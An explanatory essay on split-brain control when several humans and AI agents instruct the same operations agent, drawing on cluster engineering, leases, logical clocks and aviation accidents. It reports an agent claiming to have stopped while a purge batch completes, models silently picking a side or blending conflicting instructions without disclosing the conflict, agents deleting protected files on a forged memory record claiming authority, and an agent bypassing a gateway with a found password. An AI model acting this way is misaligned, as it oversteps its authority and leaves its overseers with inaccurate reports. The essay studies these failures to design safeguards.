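# Split-brain control problems when humans and AI agents share authority

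## What split-brain control is and what can go wrong

Split-brain control is a failure in which two or more parties each act as if they had sole control of the same AI agent, or of the same thing the agent works on. The parties may be people, other agents, or a person and an agent. The failure can happen even if all of them are competent and honest, because their commands arrive at the same place and nothing there determines whose to follow. The term comes from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines and coordinate by sending messages. Engineers in that field have dealt with the same failure between servers since at least the 1980s.

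### Two servers and one disk

A cluster is a group of computers that work together so that a service survives the loss of any one of them. In a simple case, two servers share a disk, and one runs a database while the other stands by. Each sends the other a heartbeat, a short message, about once a second. When the standby stops receiving heartbeats, it takes over the database. This is correct if the first server has crashed. But if only the cable between them has failed, both servers run the database and write to the disk, and they soon corrupt the data.

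Engineers guarded against this problem before it was called split-brain. In *VAXclusters*, which described a Digital Equipment Corporation product, Kronenberg, Levy and Strecker (1986) wrote that two clusters must never share a disk controller, because data integrity could not then be guaranteed. When a machine stopped responding, the others waited about a minute, then removed it and carried on if enough members remained. If it came back later, they told it to reboot. The name was in print by 2000, when Robertson used "split-brain syndrome" in *Linux-HA Heartbeat System Design*. The phrase comes from medicine, where it describes a patient whose brain halves have lost their connection.

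A server that stops and later resumes can cause split-brain even if the network never fails, and this can be worse than a cut cable. Bottomley (2004), in *I/O Fencing*, described a server that hangs, so the standby takes over. The first server then resumes and immediately writes out the old data still in its memory. Veritas, a maker of cluster software, warns of the same sequence when a machine is halted at its console and later resumes.

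The harm depends on what the two sides share. ClusterLabs' *Why Is Fencing Necessary?* contrasts a network address, which becomes useless when two machines answer to it, with a database, where the damage can be far worse. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a database case at the code-hosting company. Maintenance work cut the link between its East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data center for 43 seconds. The database management software held a vote among the machines that could still reach each other and moved writes to the West Coast. But the East Coast databases had already accepted a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast. Each coast now had data the other lacked (954 writes, on one of the busiest clusters), so engineers could not safely switch back. Service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

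The vote produced one winner, so this was not a textbook split brain. But the old side had taken actions that the new side had no record of, and this problem recurs with agents.

### An operations agent with three principals

Suppose a company has its databases maintained by an operations agent, a language model with tools to run queries, move data between servers, delete old records and send notices to customers. Three parties, called *principals*, are authorized to instruct it. The on-call engineer handles urgent faults during the current shift. The service owner is responsible for one product, the company's online orders, and the data behind it. The scheduling agent is another program that assigns routine maintenance jobs. A *resource* is something the principals can conflict over, in this case the orders database.

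A principal is the *controller* of a resource or task only while it holds authority over it. The *authority record* is the stored statement of who the controller is, and it must be kept outside the parties it governs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires the record to survive the failure of the workers. If a handover is recorded only in the agent's conversation history, a restart can erase it.

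Most of what the agent does is harmless until it produces an *effect*, a change in the outside world that the agent cannot undo alone. Sending an email is an effect, and so is a deletion that only an engineer with a backup can repair, but drafting the deletion command is not. The *effect boundary* is the last point at which the company's software can block an action. In the example, it is a gateway in front of the database and the mail system.

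Authority should be checked just before an action takes effect because it can change hands after the agent accepts the job. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) places the critical check at the last trusted boundary before the effect. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, assigns this check to a gateway with separate privileges. It also requires the target system to check a condition and make the change in one indivisible step, so that the condition can't stop being true between the two.

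None of this helps unless every effect passes through the checking point, a condition called *complete mediation*. The condition fails if, for example, the agent can find an old administrator password in a script and use it to reach the database directly.

### Three ways it goes wrong

In the three cases below the company has an authority record, but its gateway does not yet consult it.

In the first case two incompatible commands arrive together.

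- **02:14:05** The on-call engineer, answering a disk-full alarm, orders the agent to delete order logs more than 30 days old.
- **02:14:05** The service owner, who has just heard from the company's lawyers, orders the agent to preserve every order log.
- **02:14:06** The agent's software opens a separate session for each message. Neither session has sight of the other.
- **02:14:40** The first session finishes deleting.
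- **02:14:52** The second session switches on the preservation setting and reports success.

This is a *race condition*, meaning the outcome depends on which of two events comes first. If the setting had come on a minute earlier, the deletion would have failed. Instead, the service owner has a report of success for logs that no longer exist. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a similar case from running two sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on one application. Each session wrote a database migration (a script that changes the structure of a database) and numbered it 267, and the second migration silently overwrote the first.

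The next case is a shift change, in which a replaced engineer's command arrives late.

- **08:57:30** The night engineer orders the agent to move the orders database to its standby server. The connection drops, and the message waits on the engineer's laptop.
- **09:00:00** The shift ends. The authority record now names the day engineer.
- **09:03:00** The day engineer repairs the main server and has the agent wipe the standby in order to rebuild it.
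- **09:06:12** The laptop reconnects and sends the message.
- **09:06:15** The agent directs customers' orders to a half-built server.

The message is genuine, and its sender was the controller when it was written, so an identity check would let it through. At 09:06 the night engineer has *stale authority*, which is authority that a party still acts on after it has expired, been revoked or passed to another. Bottomley's hung server had the same problem, with the server's memory in place of the laptop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes it in a software worker that pauses and loses its job to another worker without being notified. Robertson worried about a hostile version, in which an attacker records a valid command and resends it when it no longer fits. His program guarded against this with a number that rose each time the message sequence restarted. In much the same way, the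 gateway can refuse the night engineer's command by using an *epoch*, a number that rises by one each time authority changes hands. This is one form of *fencing*.

In the last case a stop order arrives while an action is under way.

- **22:30:00** The scheduling agent orders a purge of closed customer accounts in ten batches, with an email to each customer.
- **22:31:10** The service owner notices active accounts on the list and orders the agent to stop.
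- **22:31:11** The agent replies that it has stopped. Batch four is already with the database.
- **22:31:19** The database completes batch four, and the emails go out.
- **22:35:00** The scheduling agent finds six batches outstanding and starts the job again.

The agent's reply described its own state correctly but was wrong about what was happening outside it, because batch four had already crossed the effect boundary. By 22:35 this was a full split brain, since the service owner considered the purge over while the scheduling agent was running it.

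This case gets harder if the connection between the agent and the database fails at 22:31:15, because the agent then can't tell whether batch four went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* recommends asking the receiving system for its recorded result and, if it keeps no such record, leaving the outcome unresolved rather than guessing. Simply retrying could send everyone in the batch a second email.

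### Why silence settles nothing

All three cases would be easier if every party could see what the others were doing. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) explains why they cannot. When something breaks on a single computer, either everything stops together or the operating system can detect what failed. A system spread across several machines can suffer *partial failure*, in which one component fails while the others carry on, and no common observer can determine which one it was. A failed network link looks the same as a failed machine at the other end. When the link is at fault, the result is a *network partition*, in which all the parties are running but some cannot reach the others.

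Delay makes the problem worse. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a system in which the machines share no clock and every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. In such a system, one process cannot tell whether another has died or is merely slow. From this they proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement if even one process may stop without warning. They added that real systems can do better by assuming more about timing.

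The usual extra assumption is a timeout, which treats the other party as gone after a set number of seconds of silence. This is a guess, and the timeout can be too short or too long. Robertson cites a Microsoft cluster that declared a machine dead in under five seconds, whereas the VAXcluster waited a minute. A one-minute wait would probably have outlasted GitHub's 43-second break, but it would also have added a minute of downtime to every real crash.

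The right waiting time is harder to choose for an agent's principals. An engineer can be silent for half an hour because they are asleep, in a train tunnel or reading carefully. Software agents also go quiet for ordinary reasons. Meiklejohn lists rate limits, timeouts in the services they call, and long tasks. If the scheduling agent has sent nothing for ten minutes, the operations agent cannot infer that someone else may take over the scheduling agent's job. A *lease* is authority that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it, so no one has to infer from silence that the authority has ended.

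### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between *safety* properties, which require that nothing forbidden happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that what is wanted eventually happens. Acting too soon violates a safety property, while waiting too long violates a liveness property. For the orders database, a reasonable safety property is that only commands from the current controller take effect. The matching liveness property is that a valid command from the controller eventually takes effect.

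Safety alone is easy to achieve because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An operations agent that refused all commands would never have a split-brain problem, but it also wouldn't stop the disk from filling up at 02:14.

An investigator can find the moment of a safety breach in a log, but a liveness breach has no definite moment because the awaited event might still happen later. Testing for a liveness breach therefore requires a deadline, such as "within 30 seconds".

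When a system cannot stay both safe and available, its operators have to choose. GitHub chose safety and paused some of its services for hours to protect data it had already accepted. Designers need to make this choice for an agent in advance by defining a *safe state*, the condition the agent enters when it has no valid authority. Stopping immediately is often the wrong safe state. If an agent loses authority halfway through moving a database, finishing or undoing the move may do less damage than stopping.

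### Where agents stop resembling servers

Much of the comparison holds. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for groups of agents, argues that many failures that look like poor communication are hazards database engineers have long known, such as acting on a value that has since changed. *CoAgent* (2026) measured an example. One agent set out to correct services that were running the wrong software image, while a second agent made a trial copy of one of those services with the wrong image still in it. The first agent then fixed the three faults on its list but missed the new copy, so the system ended up wrong even though both agents had carried out their tasks faithfully.

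Meiklejohn, who spent ten years working on coordination between machines, is unsure, with good reason, how many of the older methods apply when humans and AI agents share authority.

People can cause split-brain control by acting after they have handed over authority. A server stores a new epoch number and checks each later command against it, but an engineer who handed over at 09:00 may still be thinking about the fault on the way home and send one more command by phone. Tired people also misread screens and forget who took over. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) describes a system that stops two operators from driving the same robot. It also shows each robot in white if it is free, green if the viewer controls it and red if someone else does. The lock would work without the colors, which are there because operators need to know who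 has control.

A database either parses a command or rejects it, but an agent built on a language model interprets it. The model may take "hold off on the purge" to mean the next batch, or it may understand the instruction and carry on anyway. Many cluster methods assume that a faulty machine stops. A machine that keeps running and produces wrong output has a Byzantine fault, and Meiklejohn treats every response from a language model as a possible one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts misinterpreted messages and bad handoffs among the basic failures between cooperating agents. An epoch number doesn't prevent a model from misreading or ignoring an instruction. This is a strong reason to have ordinary software refuse unauthorized actions at the effect boundary, where the check works whether or not the model has understood.

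Some conflicting actions are harder to undo than others. GitHub had logs of the stranded writes, so its staff could work out which ones to merge automatically and which users to contact. But contradictory emails cannot be merged after customers have read them. Agents also cannot always rehearse on a copy. *CoAgent* notes that much of what they work on, including production databases, cannot be forked.

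Cluster designs are least helpful for handling differences in rank. Servers in a cluster often have equal votes and decide by majority, but principals seldom have equal authority. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) treats an agreement among agents as only a proposal that a separate authority must approve, because peers can agree on something that policy forbids. Suppose that at 02:14 the scheduling agent had sided with the on-call engineer because it also needed the disk space. The vote would have been two to one for deleting the logs, but the lawyers' instruction to keep them would still have stood.

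## Conflicting commands: which one should the agent obey

At 02:14:05 the on-call engineer told the operations agent to delete old order logs, and in the same second the service owner told it to keep them. The agent can't resolve this conflict by obeying the latest command, because "latest" has no single meaning when two people send commands from two machines. That rule, which many people suggest first, works well when one person has changed their mind.

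### What "latest" means without a shared clock

The "latest" command could mean the one sent last, according to the clock on the sender's laptop. But clocks drift, and if the engineer's runs three seconds fast, the engineer's command will override any sent less than three seconds after it. "Latest" could also mean the command that reached the agent last, which depends on network delays. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave a case in which arrival order is wrong. One process sends a request to a central scheduler and then writes to a second process, which responds by sending the scheduler its own request. The second request can arrive first. In the same way, the service owner might order the agent to preserve all logs and then message the engineer, who follows up with a narrower order to preserve everything except debugging output. If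 the owner's order is delayed and arrives second, the agent will mistake it for a correction of the engineer's.

Lamport defined order by possible influence instead of by time. Event *a* *happened before* event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if both occur on one machine and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Even orders sent ten minutes apart from different machines are concurrent if no chain of messages connects the first to the second.

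A *logical clock* turns this relation into numbers. Each machine keeps a counter and raises it between any two of its own events. It attaches the current value to every message it sends, and the receiving machine raises its own counter above that value. In the usual version, which Blanton (2026) teaches to university students in *Logical Time*, the receiver takes the larger of its own counter and the received value, then adds one. These rules guarantee that if a → b, then C(a) < C(b), where C is the counter's value at an event.

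The events around 02:14 might look like this, with every counter starting at 1:

| Machine | Event | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sends the disk-full alarm | 2 |
| Engineer's laptop | Receives the alarm | 3 |
| Engineer's laptop | Sends "delete" | 4 |
| Owner's laptop | Opens the lawyers' letter | 2 |
| Owner's laptop | Sends "preserve" | 3 |
| Agent | Receives "preserve" | 4 |
| Agent | Receives "delete" | 5 |

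The delete order is numbered 4 and the preserve order 3, so an agent that obeys the higher number deletes the logs. But no chain of messages leads from either order to the other, so they are concurrent, and their numbers reflect only how much each laptop had been doing. If the owner had opened two more emails first, the preserve order would have been numbered 5 and the agent would have kept the logs. A cause always has a lower number than its effect, but a lower number doesn't prove that one order led to the other.

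Lamport broke ties with an arbitrary ranking of the machines, so every machine could work out the same order. A replicated log needs that agreement, but the command that wins under the agreed order may not be the right one to obey.

To tell whether two commands are concurrent, software can use a *vector clock*, which keeps a separate count of events for each machine. Each command carries the number of events its sender knew about from the agent, the engineer and the owner, in that order: (1, 2, 0) for the delete command and (0, 0, 2) for the preserve command. One command happened before the other only if none of its counts is higher than the other's. Here each command has a higher count somewhere, so neither sender had seen the other's command.

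Numbering commands can still put them in the wrong order when people communicate outside the system. Lamport described a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The system has no record of the call and may put the friend's request first. One of Lamport's remedies was for the caller to pass on the first request's number, so that the friend's request could get a higher one. Similarly, an engineer who has just spoken to the service owner could quote the number of the owner's command, so that the engineer's own command gets a higher one.

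### Rules that pick a winner

If two commands are concurrent and incompatible, the agent needs a rule that someone chose beforehand. The simplest is *last writer wins*, which usually means the last command the system happened to process. It suits settings that anyone can change back, such as the hour of a nightly backup. It fails in the 02:14 case, where the preservation setting came last and prevailed, but the logs were already gone. The sender whose command is overridden also isn't told, as with the two database migrations that were both numbered 267. The rule also favors repetition, so a scheduling agent that reissues its job every minute will override any human who gives an order once.

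*Fixed rank* avoids this. If the company ranks the service owner above the on-call engineer, and the engineer above the scheduling agent, the logs survive. But the owner's standing order to keep the store online could later block the engineer from disconnecting a database that intruders are copying, even though the owner knows less about what is happening. A ranking that covers every subject will produce such cases, so it is better to rank principals separately for each resource and kind of action.

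The worst known case of conflicting commands with no set priority is the midair collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing freighter were at the same height on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to the report of Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (2004), the air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller could not see the TCAS orders and repeated the instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

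The Tupolev crew's choice had some support in their operating manual, which described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators judged the international rules to be incomplete and partly contradictory.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that TCAS orders take precedence over controllers' instructions. Pilots must follow a TCAS order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not maneuver in the direction opposite to the one ordered. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

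Requiring pilots to follow TCAS over an air traffic controller puts a machine above a person, but only for one kind of maneuver and usually for less than a minute. The rule favors the source with fresher information, and pilots and controllers learn it before they need it. It also depends on crews obeying, because TCAS can separate two aircraft only if neither crew flies the wrong way. Later versions of the software are better at reversing an order when the other aircraft doesn't comply.

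A third option is for the agent to obey *the more restrictive command*. This would have saved the logs at 02:14, and it doesn't require ranking people. But the disk would have kept filling until the database stopped taking orders, and anyone able to send a prohibition could have stopped the agent from acting. The agent also can't always tell which command is more restrictive. A customer's request to erase personal data and a court's order to keep it both restrict what the company may do. Stopping isn't always the cautious choice either, for example when a database move is half finished, and stop orders also have timing problems.

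### Adding the inputs together

Software can also combine the commands. If the engineer asks for 50 more database connections and the scheduling agent asks for 20 fewer, the agent receiving both commands could add 30. Modern Airbus airliners combine pilots' inputs this way. Each pilot has a sidestick that isn't mechanically linked to the other. When both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two movements together, up to the limit of a single stick. If one pilot pushes forward and the other pulls back by the same amount, the inputs cancel out. Lights and a spoken "dual input" warn the pilots when both are moving their sticks, and either pilot can press a button to cut out the other stick.

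Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014, killing all 162 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2015) reported that, after the stall warning began, the copilot pulled the stick almost fully back while the captain pushed slightly forward. The aircraft added the two inputs, and the result was a command to raise the nose, when recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The captain had also called out "pull down", although pulling the stick raises the nose. Dual input left the captain's correction with almost no effect, though it did not start the emergency.

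The priority button has a weakness too, because the last pilot to press it gets control. France's accident investigators (2012) found that on Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot took priority and the other took it back almost immediately, without saying so.

Adding commands together works best when they are quantities and both parties can feel the result. Older airliners have linked control columns, so a pilot who pushes feels the other one pulling. An agent's principals have no such link unless someone builds one, and most of their commands aren't quantities. If one principal wants to delete logs older than 30 days and the other wants to keep them all because of a legal hold, a compromise of 60 days breaks the hold and may not free enough space.

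### Consent and escalation

Under a *veto* rule, the agent acts only if every relevant principal agrees. This differs from choosing the more restrictive of two commands, because a principal's silence also blocks the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling agents in regulated businesses, calls this rule "all-of" authority and makes it the default. Under the alternative, "any-of" authority, any one qualified principal can approve an action, as when any senior doctor can authorize an emergency exception. The designer has to declare any-of authority explicitly for each kind of action.

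With a veto in place, the deletion at 02:14 would have waited for the service owner, who was awake and would have refused. On most nights the owner is asleep, so routine clean-ups would wait until morning. Treating silence as consent after a while would avoid that delay, but the agent would again have to guess what silence means, which is what makes timeouts unreliable.

*Escalation* passes the conflict to a person, who can ask both senders what they need. In the 02:14 conflict, this gives it an advantage over every other rule, because the person will learn that the engineer wants disk space and the owner wants the logs. Copying the logs to other storage before clearing the disk satisfies both. A language model might well propose this itself, and it could send the proposal to both principals without having the power to decide between them.

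Besanson observes that escalation works only while the average wait is shorter than the time left to prevent or undo the harm. In a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, the SARC design sent about 160 events to human reviewers. Two reviewers taking six minutes per case could keep up, because they were busy only about 42% of the time. Waits grow steeply as reviewers get busier. For one reviewer with randomly arriving cases and an average of six minutes per case, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 6 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 6 minutes if the reviewer is busy 50% of the time and 54 minutes at 90%. If the disk has twenty minutes left, a 54-minute wait makes escalation useless, so the agent also needs a default action to take while it waits.

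### What models do when nobody has set a rule

Many agents have no such rule, which leaves the choice to the model. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving five small and mid-sized models prompts that assigned two opposing roles with equal authority. They used eight pairs of roles, such as buyer and seller or risk-taker and risk-avoider. For each pair, the models answered 20 ordinary task questions, 10 leaning towards each role, and one direct question about whether the roles were compatible. Another model then labeled the answers.

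When asked directly, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time, but they stated it in only 22% of their answers while doing the tasks. In another 36%, they mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and in the remaining 42% they mentioned none. The models followed one role in 45% of answers, blended the two in 30%, presented them separately in 23%, and refused or asked which role to follow in only 2%.

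Some of the blends favored one role. Lee and colleagues scored each answer's position between the two roles, and 35% of the apparent compromises were off center. When a second model relabeled the answers, that figure rose to 54%, so it depends heavily on which model labels the answers. The shares of answers that took a side, blended the roles or addressed them separately barely changed. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. The order of the roles hardly mattered, with the first one favored in 52.5% of the answers that leaned. The phrasing mattered much more. Merging both descriptions without naming the roles made the models more likely to pick a side, while listing the roles separately made them more likely to answer for each in turn.

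The conflicting instructions came from roles within one English prompt rather than from two people, and stronger models may disclose more. But if the operations agent behaved similarly, the service owner could receive a plausible "compromise" on the logs and never learn that there had been a conflict.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how AI agents handle conflicting instructions about deleting files. The main trials used 29 hosted models in a simulated workspace. One record in the agent's memory told it to preserve the files, and another falsely claimed authority to delete them. The paper appeared in August 2026, and an October revision corrected its interpretation of the main results. Under the rule Leong fixed in advance, the models made a forbidden deletion in 1.21% of 14,294 trials, but that rule missed commands to delete a folder *containing*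 the protected one. A rule that includes those commands, which Leong chose after seeing the data, gives 12.9% for the same trials. Counting any deletion command gives 20.2%.

In a separate test, all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason for deleting the files but claimed no authority. This suggests that the models were partly acting on whatever they found in memory rather than comparing the sources' ranks. The failures largely disappeared when the system prompt prohibited deletion, so an explicit rule helps even if it is only text.

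Leong also tested a checking program outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials no files outside the permitted area were deleted. But in 31 of 42 trials, a sender with valid permission got files inside that area deleted in violation of the intended policy. A gateway that checks only identity and permission would have the same gap at 02:14. It would let both orders through, because the engineer and the owner are both genuine and each has valid permission. The gateway also needs a rule for which order takes precedence.

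### What developers tell their models

The companies that train the models publish rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, include a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build applications, and from users. Each instruction has an "authority level", and the higher level prevails. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had the model follow the later one, a "last writer wins" rule.

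OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment where instructions run out, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". The revision also updates the chain of command, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

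Such a hierarchy handles a user who contradicts a developer, but it is much less help when the engineer and the service owner disagree, because both are users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and notes that standard chat formats give all human input a single "user" role. Unless the developer adds names and ranks, the model has no reliable way to tell that two messages came from people with different authority. If it follows a rule favoring the later message, it then treats two people's conflicting commands as if one person had changed their mind.

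Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with this more directly. It lets an operator, the business deploying the model, specify which users have authority over which matters. One user might control a project's design and another its resources. If an operator's instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should lean towards it. This combines rank by subject with the more-restrictive rule, and it would suit the orders database fairly well. The company would still have to write down who controls what, and Leong's results are a reason to enforce that list at the gateway as well as in the prompt.

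### Whether a model may arbitrate

Designers disagree about how much a language model should decide when commands conflict. *S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home in which separate agents handle safety, health, energy, climate and other areas. If two agents send different commands to one device, the safety agent wins if it is one of them. Otherwise a language model chooses, using the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities. If the model fails to answer, the software scores each agent, basing 60% of the score on how often the system has accepted that agent's past decisions and 40% on the agent's fixed priority. If that fails too, the agent with the highest priority wins. The system logs every conflict and the reason for the result.

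Rangila and colleagues report that this procedure resolved all conflicts and always preserved the safety agent's decisions. Both results follow from the design, since the last step always produces a winner and nothing can overrule the safety agent. They don't show whether the model chose well. A poor choice may not matter much in a dispute over a thermostat, because a resident who feels cold can reverse the decision in seconds.

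SARC forbids the way the smart home resolves conflicts. Besanson requires designers either to settle a conflict in advance with a precedence rule or to escalate it, and rejects letting agents negotiate in natural language because nobody could audit the result. The smart home partly meets this objection by logging who won and why. But the model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, and the next similar conflict could go the other way. Besanson's simulation tested purchasing limits and approvals, not disputes between principals, so the ban is based on argument rather than data. The argument still seems strong enough to justify the ban for irreversible actions, such as deleting the order logs.

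When escalations compete, SARC ranks them by the source of the obligation, with regulations first, then contracts, then operational needs. If this ranking were extended to commands, the lawyers' hold would outrank the disk alarm regardless of who sent each order or when. Each command would then have to include its reason, and someone other than the sender would have to verify it, because senders could otherwise gain priority by falsely calling their requests legal requirements.

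## Leases: authority that expires unless renewed

Any rule for ranking commands depends on a current record of who holds which authority, and that record goes out of date when a controller disappears without handing over its authority. A lease limits how long the record can stay wrong, because both sides agree beforehand when the authority will end.

### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed the method for workstations that had no disks and kept copies of files from a shared server. Keeping a copy saved the workstation from asking the server at every read, but the copy went stale if somebody else changed the original. A lease prevents this as follows:

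1. A workstation asks for a file, and the server sends it with a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. Until the ten seconds are up, the workstation reads its own copy without contacting the server.
3. After that, it must renew the lease before reading the file again. If the file has changed, the server sends the new version.
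4. When another workstation wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. A holder that approves discards its copy.
5. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits until that holder's lease has expired and then makes the change.

While a change is waiting, the server grants no new leases on the file, since a steady stream of readers could otherwise postpone the change forever. The server must also honor its leases after a crash. It can do this by storing only the longest term it has granted, rather than every lease, and delaying all changes for that long after it restarts.

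For the operations agent, the gateway plays the server's role and the controller plays the workstation's. Many workstations could hold leases on one file, but the orders database needs a single leaseholder. If the service owner wants control while the engineer has the lease, the gateway first sends the engineer a request to release it. If the engineer doesn't answer, the owner waits until the lease expires.

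The holder gets slightly less time than the server grants. Gray and Cheriton give the effective term as:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the time a message spends on the network, and m_proc is the time a machine needs to send or receive a message. The formula counts m_proc twice because the server sends the lease and the workstation receives it. The allowance ε covers disagreement between their clocks, and the maximum keeps the result from falling below zero. If the network takes 0.2 seconds, each machine takes 0.05 seconds and the clocks may differ by 0.1 seconds, a ten-second lease gives its holder 9.6 seconds of use. A lease of 0.3 seconds gives its holder no usable time and is worse than no lease, because changes still have to wait for it.

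Short leases also mean more renewals. To measure the effect, Gray and Cheriton recorded the file traffic from one workstation while it recompiled part of a research operating system called V. It read files 0.864 times a second, and without leases it would have had to check with the server at every read. With a ten-second lease, each renewal covers the read that triggers it and about 8.64 more, so the workstation checks only about a tenth as often (1/9.64). Since checking made up 30% of the server's traffic, the total fell by 27%. Leases that never expired would have saved only a little more. The recording covered just one workstation, so the results for files that several people change are estimates from a model.

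### Clocks that run fast or slow

Leases depend on clocks, and only some clock errors are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may allow a change before the holder's lease has ended. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease that has ended. A slow server clock or a fast holder clock only causes extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton note that the clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as their drift has a known limit and the server states the lease as a duration.

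The safe waiting time follows from that limit. Suppose each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction ρ, so that in one real second it counts between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ seconds. The holder notes its clock reading before it asks for the lease and stops when it has counted L seconds. With the slowest permitted clock, it stops L/(1 − ρ) real seconds after it asked. The grantor starts counting later, when it grants the lease. With the fastest permitted clock, it counts 1 + ρ seconds in each real second, so by the time the holder stops, the grantor may have counted almost

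L(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

seconds. The grantor must wait at least that long on its own clock before giving the lease to anyone else. For L = 60 seconds and ρ = 1%, the wait is 60 × 1.01/0.99, or 61.2 seconds. The price of this margin is a short gap in which nobody has control. If the errors go the other way, with a fast holder and a slow grantor, the gap is about 2.4 seconds.

A 1% allowance for clock drift is generous. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by about 20 parts per million, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). At that rate, the grantor needs to add only 2.4 milliseconds to a 60-second lease.

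The holder has to start counting before it sends its request. If it started when the reply arrived, a reply that spent 20 seconds on the network would give the holder 20 extra seconds, which no allowance for drift would cover. The formula also assumes that clocks run steadily. Someone may set a clock back, so software should time leases with a counter that only goes up. On Linux, the usual counter of this kind doesn't include time the machine spends asleep, so an engineer who closes a laptop for an hour could open it to find the lease apparently still valid. The formula can't correct for this, because a stopped clock has ρ = 1, which makes the wait infinite.

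### Pauses and late starts

Even with perfect clocks, the waiting rule guarantees only that the old lease has ended before the new one begins. Actions started under the old lease may still be running.

- **Second 58** The agent checks the engineer's lease, which is valid.
- **Second 59** The agent sends the database an order to delete old logs. The deletion will take 20 seconds.
- **Second 60** The lease expires.
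- **Second 61.2** The gateway grants the service owner a lease.
- **Second 62** The owner has the agent start copying the logs to other storage.
- **Second 79** The deletion finishes, and the copy is missing some of the logs.

A pause can also make an agent act after its lease has expired, even if the action itself is instantaneous. Suppose the agent checks the lease at second 40, and then its machine freezes for 30 seconds. When it resumes at second 70, it sends the command without checking again. A second check just before sending makes this less likely, but the machine can also freeze after that check. Agents built on language models have long pauses even when nothing is wrong. In Deochake's tests with GPT-4o-mini, each model call took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so a lease check made before the call could be nearly nine seconds old when the agent acted.

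The gateway can prevent late starts by refusing any action that might outlast the lease. This requires a firm limit on how long the action can run, which many databases can enforce by canceling statements that exceed it. With a 30-second limit, the gateway would have refused the deletion from second 30 onwards. Fencing can deal with pauses by having the system that receives a command reject it if its epoch number is old.

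Work handed to other systems can outlive a lease by much more than 20 seconds. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and operations that an outside provider has already accepted. The provider may check the agent's credential only when it accepts the job. In the purge of customer accounts, emails waiting at the mail company would go out even if every lease had expired.

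### How long a person's lease should last

Software can renew a lease every few seconds without trouble. When a person has to renew it, the choice of term is much harder:

| Lease term | Renewals in an eight-hour shift | Longest wait to replace an absent holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours |

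An engineer who has to renew a lease every minute will soon click without reading, or write a script that clicks. But if the lease lasts four hours and the disk will be full in twenty minutes, the disk may fill while the service owner waits for an absent engineer's lease to expire.

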